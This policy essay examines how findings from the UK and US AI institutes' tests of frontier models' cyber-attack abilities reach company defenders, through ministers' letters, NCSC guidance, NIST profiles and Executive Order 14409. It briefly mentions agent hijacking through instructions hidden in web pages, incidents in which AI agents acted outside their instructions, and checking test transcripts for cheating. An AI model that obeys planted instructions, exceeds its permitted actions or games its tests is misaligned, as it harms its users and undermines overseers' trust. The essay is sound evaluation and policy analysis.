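- Recent tests, including AISI's, indicated that AI's cyber capabilities were accelerating faster than expected.
- AISI assessed that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

From these, the ministers concluded that businesses should plan for AI capabilities to increase rapidly over the next year. They then asked business leaders to do three things.

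The first was to take cyber security seriously at the top of the organisation. A board that had not recently discussed cyber risk should do so at its next meeting, and regularly after that. Boards should use the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, and smaller businesses should use the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit. Every organisation should also plan and rehearse its response to a serious incident, and consider how insurance could help it recover.

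The second was to get a Cyber Essentials certificate and try to build the scheme's requirements into supply chains. Large organisations should use the Cyber Assessment Framework. The third was to follow the NCSC's advice and join Early Warning, its free service for telling organisations about possible attacks on them.

None of the three requests depends on AISI's tests. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the right precautions were the same for AI-driven and traditional attacks, since most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as old software, weak passwords and missing backups. That knowledge comes from incidents, and the steps for boards were already in the cyber agency's material. AISI's findings gave boards a reason to act soon. The pump maker already has its certificate, so the letter would have meant a board discussion, a rehearsal and a free registration for its directors.

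Alongside the ministers, Horne published a companion post on the NCSC's site and a letter in the *Financial Times*, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). He argued that AI would make software flaws easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit, as summarised in Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. He thought the long-term effect could still be good for security if technology suppliers used the same tools.

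*UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports more pointed comments that Horne made to Sky News a week later. He called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency". But he did not regard AI as a national security threat at that point, because the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". Security managers can conclude that familiar defences still apply, but that there is less time to put them in place. To make this judgement, Horne had to compare the models' methods with those of real intruders, whom his staff deal with every week.

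The finding also reached companies with legal security duties. On 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about AISI's evaluation. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told them to assess the risks from frontier models and take appropriate measures in line with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework. She also expected them to follow the NCSC's new note on frontier AI, and said Ofcom would contact them to check on progress. Ofcom could act quickly because the NCSC's framework already existed.

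### How a finding loses its caveats

Each time one body restates another's finding, it can drop the conditions attached to it. In April, the ministers' letter restated AISI's findings but left out conditions that appear in AISI's own accounts.

| Point | AISI | Ministers' letter |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the advance | "a step up over previous frontier models" | "substantially more capable at cyber offence" |
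| What is doubling | The length of tasks that models complete in a narrow set of cyber tests | "frontier model capabilities" |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months, estimated in February | Four months |
| Networks at risk | At least small, weakly defended ones, once the attacker has access | Not specified |
| Limits of the test | No active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts | Not mentioned |

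Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Something that doubles every four months increases eightfold in a year, compared with just under sixfold at 4.7 months and a little under threefold at eight months. The ministers' four-month figure may not have overstated the pace, because AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both performed well above its earlier trends. AISI was unsure whether the two models marked the start of a new trend.

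The change in what was doubling is harder to defend. AISI's estimate, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, was for the cyber time horizon under a low token limit and covered only the period since late 2024. "Frontier model capabilities" could mean almost anything a model does. The day after the letter, techUK, which represents British technology companies, repeated the broad version and attributed it to AISI's latest report.

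Officials did not agree on the size of the advance. Kendall and Jarvis had written "substantially", while Black told operators that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, though she also called it a clear escalation. A telecoms company that received both letters would have had trouble working out what AISI thought. Both words have some basis in AISI's summary, which reported "continued improvement" on separate puzzles and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks. The Record then printed part of the ministers' wording in quotation marks as AISI's finding, although the phrase does not appear in AISI's post.

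Most seriously, the ministers' letter did not tell directors that nobody was defending the simulated network, or that AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended one. Journalists did report these limits. The Record quoted Ciaran Martin, an Oxford professor and the NCSC's first chief executive, who likened Mythos to a brilliant striker who had so far only faced teams with no goalkeeper. Martin thought AISI had brought "much needed rigorous realism" to the debate, and he still wanted defences upgraded urgently.

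Supporters of the division can fairly reply that the caveats missing in April would not have changed the advice. The ministers asked only for basic precautions, which are worth taking even if AI can break into only weak networks. They also left out one of their better arguments for these precautions. AISI had evidence of danger to weakly defended organisations, and a company that takes the precautions properly is no longer weakly defended.

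A different division of labour may not have helped either. Ministers wrote the letter, and they would still write letters if AISI produced all the guidance. A simpler remedy is for AISI to approve any sentence that reports its findings before another body publishes it. Kendall was then the minister responsible for AISI, so this would have been easy to arrange.

The reply is weaker when the advice is expensive to follow. If the government asks companies to replace working equipment or staff a security desk at night, the companies need to know how strong the evidence is and which networks it applies to.

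### Closer cooperation by December 2026

AISI and the NCSC have never been as separate as a strict division would require. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says NCSC experts work closely with AISI to address cyber threats. In 2026, specialists from both joined weekly sessions, led by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, where they used frontier models to look for flaws in the government's public code. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* explains that tests in artificial environments had given officials only a limited understanding of real use. In the sessions, AISI's staff gained experience of real systems, and the NCSC's staff gained experience of the models.

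According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June 2026 that the NCSC had published "joint guidance with the AISI" on preparing defences for frontier AI. People who favour this division of labour can accept joint guidance so long as the NCSC publishes it and decides what goes in it.

AISI and the NCSC now cooperate on the tests too. After April, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC (AI Security Institute, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). It made the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into this better-protected network. The NCSC published its response, *A major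 step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Peter Haigh, 2026), the same day.

AISI had tested the newer of the two models from 10 to 13 November, and publication came 18 days after the last test. The NCSC very probably saw the results in advance, since the two detailed accounts appeared together. Organisations therefore got the finding and the official advice at the same time, and did not have to rely on headlines while waiting for the advice.

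This time the NCSC kept more of the caveats. It warned readers not to take the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today" (quoted in KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). Its own estimate was that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework. It added that defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks.

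That estimate required both bodies, because AISI knew what the models had done on the range and the NCSC knew how British networks compare with it. AISI's work also suggests that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, so the NCSC told organisations to expect similar abilities in freely downloadable models during 2027.

The stated limits mattered more in December because the NCSC was asking organisations to do more. Its priorities included installing some updates within hours and taking old systems off the internet, which can mean replacing equipment that still works. A finance director asked to pay for this can reasonably want to know that the evidence came from a simulated network.

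Two episodes are not enough to show that closer cooperation preserved the caveats. In April two politicians wrote a short letter to company boards, whereas in December a technical agency wrote for people who manage networks. Haigh might have been just as careful if the NCSC had never seen the range before. But the review must at least have made it easier for the agency to explain what the test had left out.

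Cooperation on the tests also has a drawback. When the NCSC reviews the design of a range and then bases advice on the results, the same mistake can affect both the tests and the advice. For example, Zero Energy had no cloud systems and no real users. If those omissions made the network unrealistically easy or hard to attack, the NCSC would be badly placed to notice, because it reviewed the design itself. SpecterOps is an outside firm, but it helped to build the range, so it is not an independent check either. AISI has partly addressed the problem by publishing a technical report, which lets other specialists examine the design and raise objections.

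### Dependence on the cyber agency

This division of work fails if the cyber agency has too few staff to use what the institute sends it. The NCSC learns what to recommend from incidents, but handling them also occupies its experts, and organisations most need new advice during a surge of attacks. The NCSC kept up in April and December, but it is part of a large intelligence service, and few countries have anything similar.

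The United States is the more worrying case. Lawmakers from both parties have complained that cuts at CISA have gone too far, according to a headline that ran alongside the news story *UK spy chief labels AI 'unstoppable force' with off., def. ramifications*. The headline is weak evidence of how the cuts have affected CISA's guidance. The risk is that CAISI could find that a new model is dangerous and publish a careful evaluation, but nobody at CISA would have time to work out what a water company should do about it.

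Having the institute write the guidance would not solve this problem in the United States, because CAISI is also short of money and leadership. It would also be a poor use of AISI's staff, who would have to learn about hospital networks and factory equipment from scratch and would have less time for testing. Lending a few AISI researchers to the NCSC, or paying for more writers there, would cost less and keep the advice in one place.

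An institute may still have to write guidance itself when the cyber agency cannot respond in time. AISI's short list of precautions in April is a reasonable model, because it gave organisations steps they could take at once and showed them where to find the rest of the guidance. France needs this less, because its national cyber agency is part of its institute.

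## The view that institutes should write or co-write the guidance

Supporters of institute authorship think defenders should hear directly from AI Safety Institute staff, who spend weeks studying how a model attacks a network. On this view, the cyber agency would still set the overall priorities, and the institute would write or co-write the parts of the guidance that depend on how AI models behave.

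### What the testers know

A published score leaves out most of what an institute learns. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps on The Last Ones, but the transcripts also show which machines the model scanned first, where it found its first password and which routes it abandoned. A hospital's security team could do more with those details than with the average.

Suppose that in eight of ten attempts a model took its first administrator password from a script left on a shared drive. Someone who had read the transcripts could quickly write the obvious advice, which is to search shared drives for stored passwords. Nobody could work that out from the average number of steps, and the cyber agency's casework might not suggest it either if most criminals were still getting in by other routes.

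The transcripts have been less informative about which defences work. Nobody was defending AISI's earlier ranges, so staff could see where models got stuck but not whether an alert security team would have stopped them. Zero Energy, the better-protected range that AISI reported on in December 2026, is a more promising source of advice.

AISI could also test a defence directly, by running the same model on the same range with and without that defence. Ten attempts under each condition would be too few. Suppose the model finished six times out of ten on an undivided network and three out of ten on a segmented one. Even if segmentation had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. With about 40 attempts on each network, AISI would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 60% to 30%.

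The experiment need not be expensive. AISI's puzzle attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens each cost less than $60. If a range attempt with a limit of 100 million tokens cost twice as much, all 80 attempts would cost less than $10,000. A cyber agency cannot learn the same thing from its casework, because it cannot rerun a real intrusion with one control changed.

Supporters of authorship argue that an institute should do more than send such results to the cyber agency, because other writers drop the conditions on a finding when they restate it, as happened in the ministers' letter of April 2026. A right to approve each sentence would let AISI prevent some errors, but not add points the writer had left out. As a co-author, AISI could include the point about stored passwords, which an official working from the published score would not know to ask about.

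Having institutes write or co-write the guidance would do less to prevent later distortion, because the pump maker's contractor would often read a paraphrase from a trade association or supplier instead of the original.

### The post that AISI wrote with the NCSC

The clearest British example of co-authorship is the post on AI for cyber defence that the two bodies wrote in spring 2026. The AI Security Institute says the post explains how defenders can use AI and describes foundations that organisations can build now to keep an advantage over attackers as models improve.

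In its notice, AISI calls the post a collaboration but does not say who wrote which part. AISI probably supplied the account of the models, while the NCSC supplied the wider threat picture and the readers. AISI presented the post as a counterpart to its recent research on attacks, and AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* lists it beside a test of seven models on two cyber ranges. An unsigned online summary, *Frontier AI Powers Offensive Cyber Ops at Scale*, reports that the models lost track of long operations, coordinated multi-step attacks poorly and performed inconsistently from one run to the next. These observations would most naturally come from the people who ran such tests. The summary also mentions an NCSC forecast of how AI will change the threat in the near term.

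The summary also reports that the models' activity set off alerts in monitored environments, which gave defenders time to respond. If the summary is accurate, the post is a good example of what supporters of institute authorship want, because a company can act on AISI's finding by paying someone to watch for alerts. But the summary is second-hand and appears to be machine-written, so it is weak evidence of the post's exact advice.

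When the post was published, no model had completed a full attack scenario. Mythos Preview did so in April, which made part of the post's description of the threat out of date. The advice to monitor networks did not depend on that detail, and in December the NCSC still thought defenders could probably detect attacks by the latest models.

Even a blog post by experts has little force. The pump maker's customers ask for Cyber Essentials and ISO/IEC 27001, and neither requires anyone to read the NCSC's blog. AISI's knowledge would probably have to affect a certificate or a standard to change what the pump maker does.

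### From a finding to a control that auditors check

The US centre seems better placed to do this because it is part of NIST. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, which are specific measures such as managing user accounts. A companion, SP 800-53A, gives assessors procedures for checking whether an organisation has put each control in place. If a test finding led NIST to add or adjust a control, auditors could check for it without inventing a new method.

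NIST is already adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are documents that select controls from the catalogue and tailor them to a particular situation. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) describes how staff choose a use of AI, assess its security risks, look for risks that existing controls do not cover, and tailor controls to close the gaps. For the first overlay, on AI that makes predictions, staff take the possible attacks and countermeasures from a NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

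CAISI asked the public for information on the security of AI agents and received more than 500 responses, which will inform an overlay for agents. It also tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads.

The taxonomy may be another route into the guidance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the draft of its new edition, is intended to inform later standards and practice guides. Hamin, the draft's named author, appears to have represented CAISI on a panel at a NIST workshop in January (NIST, 2026). The new edition concentrates on attacks on AI agents, and NIST is taking comments on it until 18 December 2026. A tester who discovers a new way to hijack an agent could add it to the taxonomy. The attack could then be matched to a control in the overlay, and an auditor could check that a company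 had that control in place. AISI is not part of a standards body, so it would need another organisation's help at each stage.

This is a strong argument for institute authorship on one subject, the security of AI systems that organisations run themselves. It gives little support for institutes writing guidance on how to keep out criminals who use AI. NIST's five planned overlay documents are an overview and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, AI development and AI agents. None covers defending an ordinary network from an attacker with a frontier model, although CAISI tests models such as GLM-5.2 for their ability to carry out such attacks.

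CAISI has also co-written guidance with cyber specialists. In October 2026 it joined CISA, the NSA and others (2026) in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intentions. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cyber AI Profile covers attackers who use AI. It builds on the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile suggests which of these outcomes matter most for a particular industry or problem.

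*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has three focus areas. **Secure** is about protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, along with their data and suppliers. An electricity company that uses AI to balance its grid would start with this area. **Defend** is about using AI for security work, such as sorting thousands of alerts or suggesting what to do during an attack. It covers mostly the same topics as the post by AISI and the NCSC. **Thwart** is about withstanding attacks that use AI, which Megas and colleagues expect to be faster, more numerous and easier to launch than other attacks.

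The draft gives each outcome in the framework a priority and some advice under each focus area. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. One outcome, PR.AA-01, is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. In practice this means knowing who and what can log in, and controlling the passwords and keys they use.

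| Focus area | Priority | Advice for PR.AA-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | Give AI systems their own identities so that staff can trace their actions |
| Defend | 2 | Use AI to flag unusual logins, and give AI defence agents traceable identities |
| Thwart | 1 | "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" |

The reason given under Thwart is that AI will make it easier for attackers to get credentials. An American company like the pump maker would therefore treat this outcome as urgent, but the entry would not give it a new kind of work. The company would take steps that a competent contractor would recommend without mentioning AI: closing the accounts of people who had left, replacing default passwords, giving its contractor separate administrator accounts and turning on multi-factor authentication.

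In May 2026 NIST showed participants in a working session how the entry might look with more material on AI agents. A possible addition under Thwart would let defensive systems act by themselves at machine speed. They could demand further proof of identity, end a session, cancel an access token or temporarily lock an account. This advice is more specific, and it follows from the speed of AI attacks, because an analyst who reads the alert in the morning is too late if an intruder can cross a network overnight. But NIST offered the addition only as an example of one of three approaches it put up for discussion.

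Test data could improve the entry. The draft gives "standard practices" a single high priority without ranking the dozen things they include that a small company might do first. An institute that had run a model against the same network with different controls could say which controls slowed the model most. A security manager could use that to decide what to do this month and what to leave until next year.

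However, CAISI does not write the profile. According to Megas and colleagues, two of the nine authors work in NIST's Applied Cybersecurity Division and the other seven work for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. The draft is based on published research, advice from specialists and public working sessions. CAISI's visible role is small. It was one of eight related projects on a panel at the January workshop, and its head of agent security briefed the May session on its work.

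CAISI and the profile's authors belong to the same agency, but CAISI did not become an author. This counts against the claim that putting an institute inside a standards agency is enough to get its findings into standards. CAISI's own recent drafting has been for other testers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for example, is about how to evaluate models, not how to protect a network.

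The profile may also be a poor place for test results. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave AI undefined, and they intend the document to cover everything from search engines to agents and to stay useful for a long time. A finding about how one model steals passwords could be out of date before the next edition. NIST could put such findings in a short supplement and update it separately.

The profile is not final yet. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. In mid-November 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new title follows the presidential order on the term "super intelligence".

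### Where an institute sits

The case for authorship is stronger in countries where the institute belongs to an organisation that already publishes security advice. Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which publishes such advice for Japanese companies, and the arrangement in France is similar. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea are based in research organisations. They could contribute a chapter on how models behave, but companies have less reason to look to them for instructions on running a network. In the European Union, the AI Office is part of the European Commission, while a separate agency, ENISA, specialises in cyber security, so co-authorship would require two EU bodies to agree on a text, as AISI and the NCSC did.

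CAISI's experience is a reason for some caution even about Japan and France. Co-authorship is easier to arrange when the institute and the guidance writers are in the same organisation, but someone still has to put the institute's staff on the drafting team.

### Objections and replies

The institutes may have too few people to write guidance as well as test models. NIST took a year to produce its preliminary draft and consulted a group of more than 6,500 people. CAISI has a small budget and could not take on a document of that size without giving up a good deal of testing. AISI has more staff, but it too would have to choose between writing guidance and building harder cyber ranges.

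Contributing a few pages would take much less work. When AISI's staff read transcripts to check for cheating, they could also note which obstacles stopped a model and which it got past. Most of the work of obtaining this information would be testing that AISI does anyway.

The institutes' lack of incident data is a more serious objection. An institute that does not know how many companies leave passwords in scripts might put a rare danger at the top of its list of priorities.

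The UK government's trial of frontier models on its own code only partly fills this gap. Intertek (2026), a testing company, reports that the trial lasted a month and covered code from nine government organisations. It did not include simulated attacks on networks. AISI's staff could therefore learn from it what kinds of flaw models find in real code, but not how an intruder moves through a real organisation.

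In joint guidance, the cyber agency supplies the knowledge the institute lacks. For example, the NCSC can say whether stored passwords are a common problem in British companies, and AISI can add how quickly a model finds them. An institute writing alone would lack the agency's knowledge, and its guidance on ordinary attacks would be worse than the agency's.

An institute could, however, reasonably take the lead on guidance about containing an AI agent that acts outside its instructions and preserving a record of what it did. AISI has direct experience of such incidents from its own tests in July 2026. In the United States, an obvious place for this guidance is NIST's general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of those guidelines among its areas for future work.

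More authors could also mean more documents. An American security manager who wants NIST's advice on AI can already consult a framework for managing AI risk, the draft profile, the taxonomy and the plans for the overlays. The profile's tables alone fill about 70 pages. A separate guide from CAISI would be one more document, and a small company would probably read none of them. The institutes can avoid this by adding to documents that already have readers, as AISI and the NCSC did with their single post on the NCSC's site.

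The remaining worry is that an institute would be evaluating its own advice. If AISI recommended network segmentation and then tested it on a cyber range, its staff would choose the network, the model and the number of attempts. Without being dishonest, they might choose a design in which segmentation worked well, and a failed result would embarrass the people who wrote the recommendation.

NIST is in a similar position, since it writes both the catalogue of controls and the procedures for checking them. But others use those procedures to assess organisations, and NIST does not decide whether a company passes. An institute could achieve some of the same separation by letting the cyber agency choose which controls to test, publishing the test design in advance and committing to release the result whatever it is.

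With those safeguards, an institute that tested its own advice would deserve more trust, because readers would see when a recommendation had failed. The safeguards would be especially important at CAISI, which has published few of its evaluations. If CAISI recommended a control and kept the test results private, companies could go on paying for a control that CAISI staff knew did not work.

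## The view that findings should reach defenders through restricted channels

Some people would defend CAISI's silence about most of its tests. They think an institute's most detailed findings should go only to those who can act on them, such as software suppliers, intelligence agencies and the operators of power grids. Everyone else would get the advice without the evidence behind it. The United States moved much closer to this arrangement in 2026. In December, the discovery of weaknesses in widely used encryption showed how the arrangement works under pressure.

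### Reasons to withhold

A criminal can read a public report as easily as a security manager can. Publishing that a model completed 22 of 32 steps does little harm, but publishing the transcript of a successful attack is more dangerous because it may contain commands that would work on any network running the same software. Criminals could also use the scaffold and instructions that got the best results from the model. A defender often needs only the conclusion, such as which setting to change.

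The case for restricted channels is strongest for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the supplier privately, the supplier writes a patch, and the details come out once customers have had time to install it. AI has made the last stage riskier. As the ExploitBench results showed, the strongest models can often turn a patch into a working attack on unpatched software. A patch therefore helps a criminal with such a model build an attack, and announcing the flaw early provides that help before any patch exists.

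Secrecy can also improve the tests. Intelligence agencies know how particular states break into networks and could build those methods into a cyber range. They would be reluctant to if the institute had to publish the design, because those states would learn which of their methods had been noticed. Secret tasks stay useful for longer, because models cannot look up the answers.

Developers restrict access for similar reasons. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its strongest cyber functions to trusted testers at first.

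These are good reasons to withhold transcripts, unfixed flaws and test designs, but poor reasons to withhold a score or a finding that network segmentation slowed a model down. An institute can publish results without releasing the tests behind them, as AISI already does with scores on private tasks.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order creates two restricted channels, one for AI models before their release and one for software flaws.

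The first channel starts with a classified benchmark that tests what models can do in cyber operations. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop it and to set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish anything.

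A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together to strengthen critical infrastructure. A hospital group or a bank might then use the model to find its own weaknesses before criminals get anything similar. An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government 90 days of access, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group.

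All of this is voluntary. The order says that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The second channel is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which deals with flaws in ordinary software. If three companies use AI to scan the same remote-access program and all find the same flaw, the supplier might receive three reports in different forms, along with dozens of false alarms from other scans. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate how patches are distributed. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily, and the order gives the clearinghouse no power to make a supplier write a patch.

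| Body | Clearinghouse | Models before release |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Sets it up | Helps develop the benchmark and the access framework |
| NSA | Advises the Treasury | Helps develop both, and its director decides which models qualify |
| Homeland Security, through CISA | Advises the Treasury | Helps develop both, and advises the NSA on which models qualify |
| Commerce, through NIST | No stated role | Advises on the benchmark and the framework |

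The order never names CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, advises on the benchmark but is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult about a particular model. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that even the reference to NIST's director was added late.

This is a small part for CAISI, the US body with the most experience of testing frontier models for developers. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical experts in government, notes that OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to do the evaluations. It also cites reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on these evaluations. CAISI's staff may do some of the testing, but the order gives them no say over what happens to the results.

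### Progress since June

CISA acted first. In June its acting director, Nick Andersen, said CISA would give federal agencies access to an AI platform within days and soon issue binding directives, Cybersecurity Dive reported. He also promised to help the Treasury set up the clearinghouse. By then CISA had lost more than a thousand staff, including many of its specialists in AI security.

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July and the benchmark by 1 August. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 9 July, noted that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The Treasury also had little experience of AI policy before 2026. The research service warned that gathering details of models and flaws in federal systems could make those systems a target.

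There is better evidence that the government is reviewing models. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI during US reviews, which implies that such reviews were taking place. But the order does not require the agencies to report which models they have designated or how many flaws the clearinghouse has helped to fix, so a security manager outside the two channels cannot tell whether they are working well or hardly at all.

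### What institutes may see and say

The institutes' own access also depends on agreements with developers. CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover testing before release, some of it in classified settings. The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding, which are statements of intent, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

None of this guarantees that the public will learn anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These terms protect legitimate secrets, such as how a model works. Without them, developers would be less willing to share a model.

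CAISI has published only a handful of its more than 40 evaluations, and all those published since it was renamed concern Chinese models. The terms of access could explain this, because most of these models are free to download and CAISI owes their developers no confidentiality. A political preference for criticising Chinese products could also explain it.

Models that companies keep for their own use are even harder to see. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a think tank's collection of comments, researcher Joe O'Brien points out that companies deploy their strongest models internally first and never release some of them. He wants the benchmark to cover internal models too. Under the order, a developer may ask for an assessment of any model under development, but the 30 days of access come before a planned release to partners. The government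 might therefore never get to test a model with no planned release.

The omission matters for guidance because an internal model can reveal a danger that no public model would. In December 2026, that happened.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact exchange secrets over the internet. Each publishes one key and keeps another private, and security depends on a mathematical problem too hard for an attacker to solve in practice. The two most common systems are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so in recent years NIST has published post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Organisations had expected to spend years moving to them.

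On 2 December the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies supported the NSA's call. British and Australian agencies gave similar public advice (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

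Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, explain their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They said that the post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Neither company mentioned AISI, CAISI or the new clearinghouse.

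Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

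Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it published details of two AI-assisted attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. Publication did not harm defenders, and it let other researchers check the work. The December weaknesses affect systems in use, so the companies had a much better reason to keep them secret.

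#### Whether the secret could be kept

Within about a day, people outside the channel began to work out what the weaknesses were. In its guidance, the NSA told operators which encryption methods to remove. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared these with the methods the NSA tolerated and concluded that the most common elliptic curves, which use 256-bit numbers, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might be safe for now. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes this analysis alongside a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

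Valsorda's conclusion is an inference and may be wrong. But useful advice has to tell people what to replace, and a careful reader can work out the flaw from that. The agencies could only have hidden more by giving vaguer advice.

The companies' best argument for secrecy is that someone who infers which algorithm is weak still has much to do before they have a working attack. The companies' methods remain secret, and a criminal gang could not recreate them from a list of algorithms. A foreign intelligence service with good mathematicians and its own AI models might be able to, especially once it knew which algorithms to study.

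Time matters more here than it does for an ordinary flaw. A supplier can often patch a program in weeks, but replacing cryptography means changing browsers, servers, bank cards and factory equipment made by thousands of companies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hostile state has a 5% chance each month of making the same discovery. The chance that it has done so after n months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

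| Time needed for the fix | Chance of rediscovery |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 5% |
| 7 months, to mid-2027 | 30% |
| 4 years, to the end of 2030 | 91% |

The true monthly figure is unknown, but it is unlikely to be tiny, because two American companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other. States can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, and the NSA says they are already recording them. Secrecy can therefore allow some time for the move to new standards, but relying on it until 2030 would be reckless.

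#### The cost of saying too little

The advice to move to post-quantum standards was sound whichever algorithm was weak. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA also urged operators to build "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the whole system. An organisation could start on both without knowing which algorithm was weak.

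An organisation could not easily tell how fast to upgrade. The NSA told operators of secret networks to move "immediately", the NCSC kept to 2030, and the two companies that knew most were aiming for mid-2027. Different systems may justify different dates, but organisations had no evidence for judging which date suited theirs. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security specialist, warned that hurried upgrades cost more than planned ones and can take important systems out of service. He adds in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST's only statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private disclosures.

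Some of the confusion was avoidable. Anthropic had published separate research on 30 November about a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, and the NSA's announcement two days later did not make clear whether it concerned the same work. Some readers could have concluded that the new standards were the ones in danger. The NCSC corrected this on 3 December, but the NSA could have prevented it by adding one sentence to its announcement, without helping an attacker. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages left even experts unsure how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrencies fell sharply and security companies' shares rose.

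### Organisations outside the channel

Restricted channels favour organisations that are already well connected. Cloudflare got a briefing, but the pump maker's contractor did not. The order calls for better tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but it does not specify how the government will choose trusted partners. Large companies with security clearances and staff in Washington are the easiest to choose.

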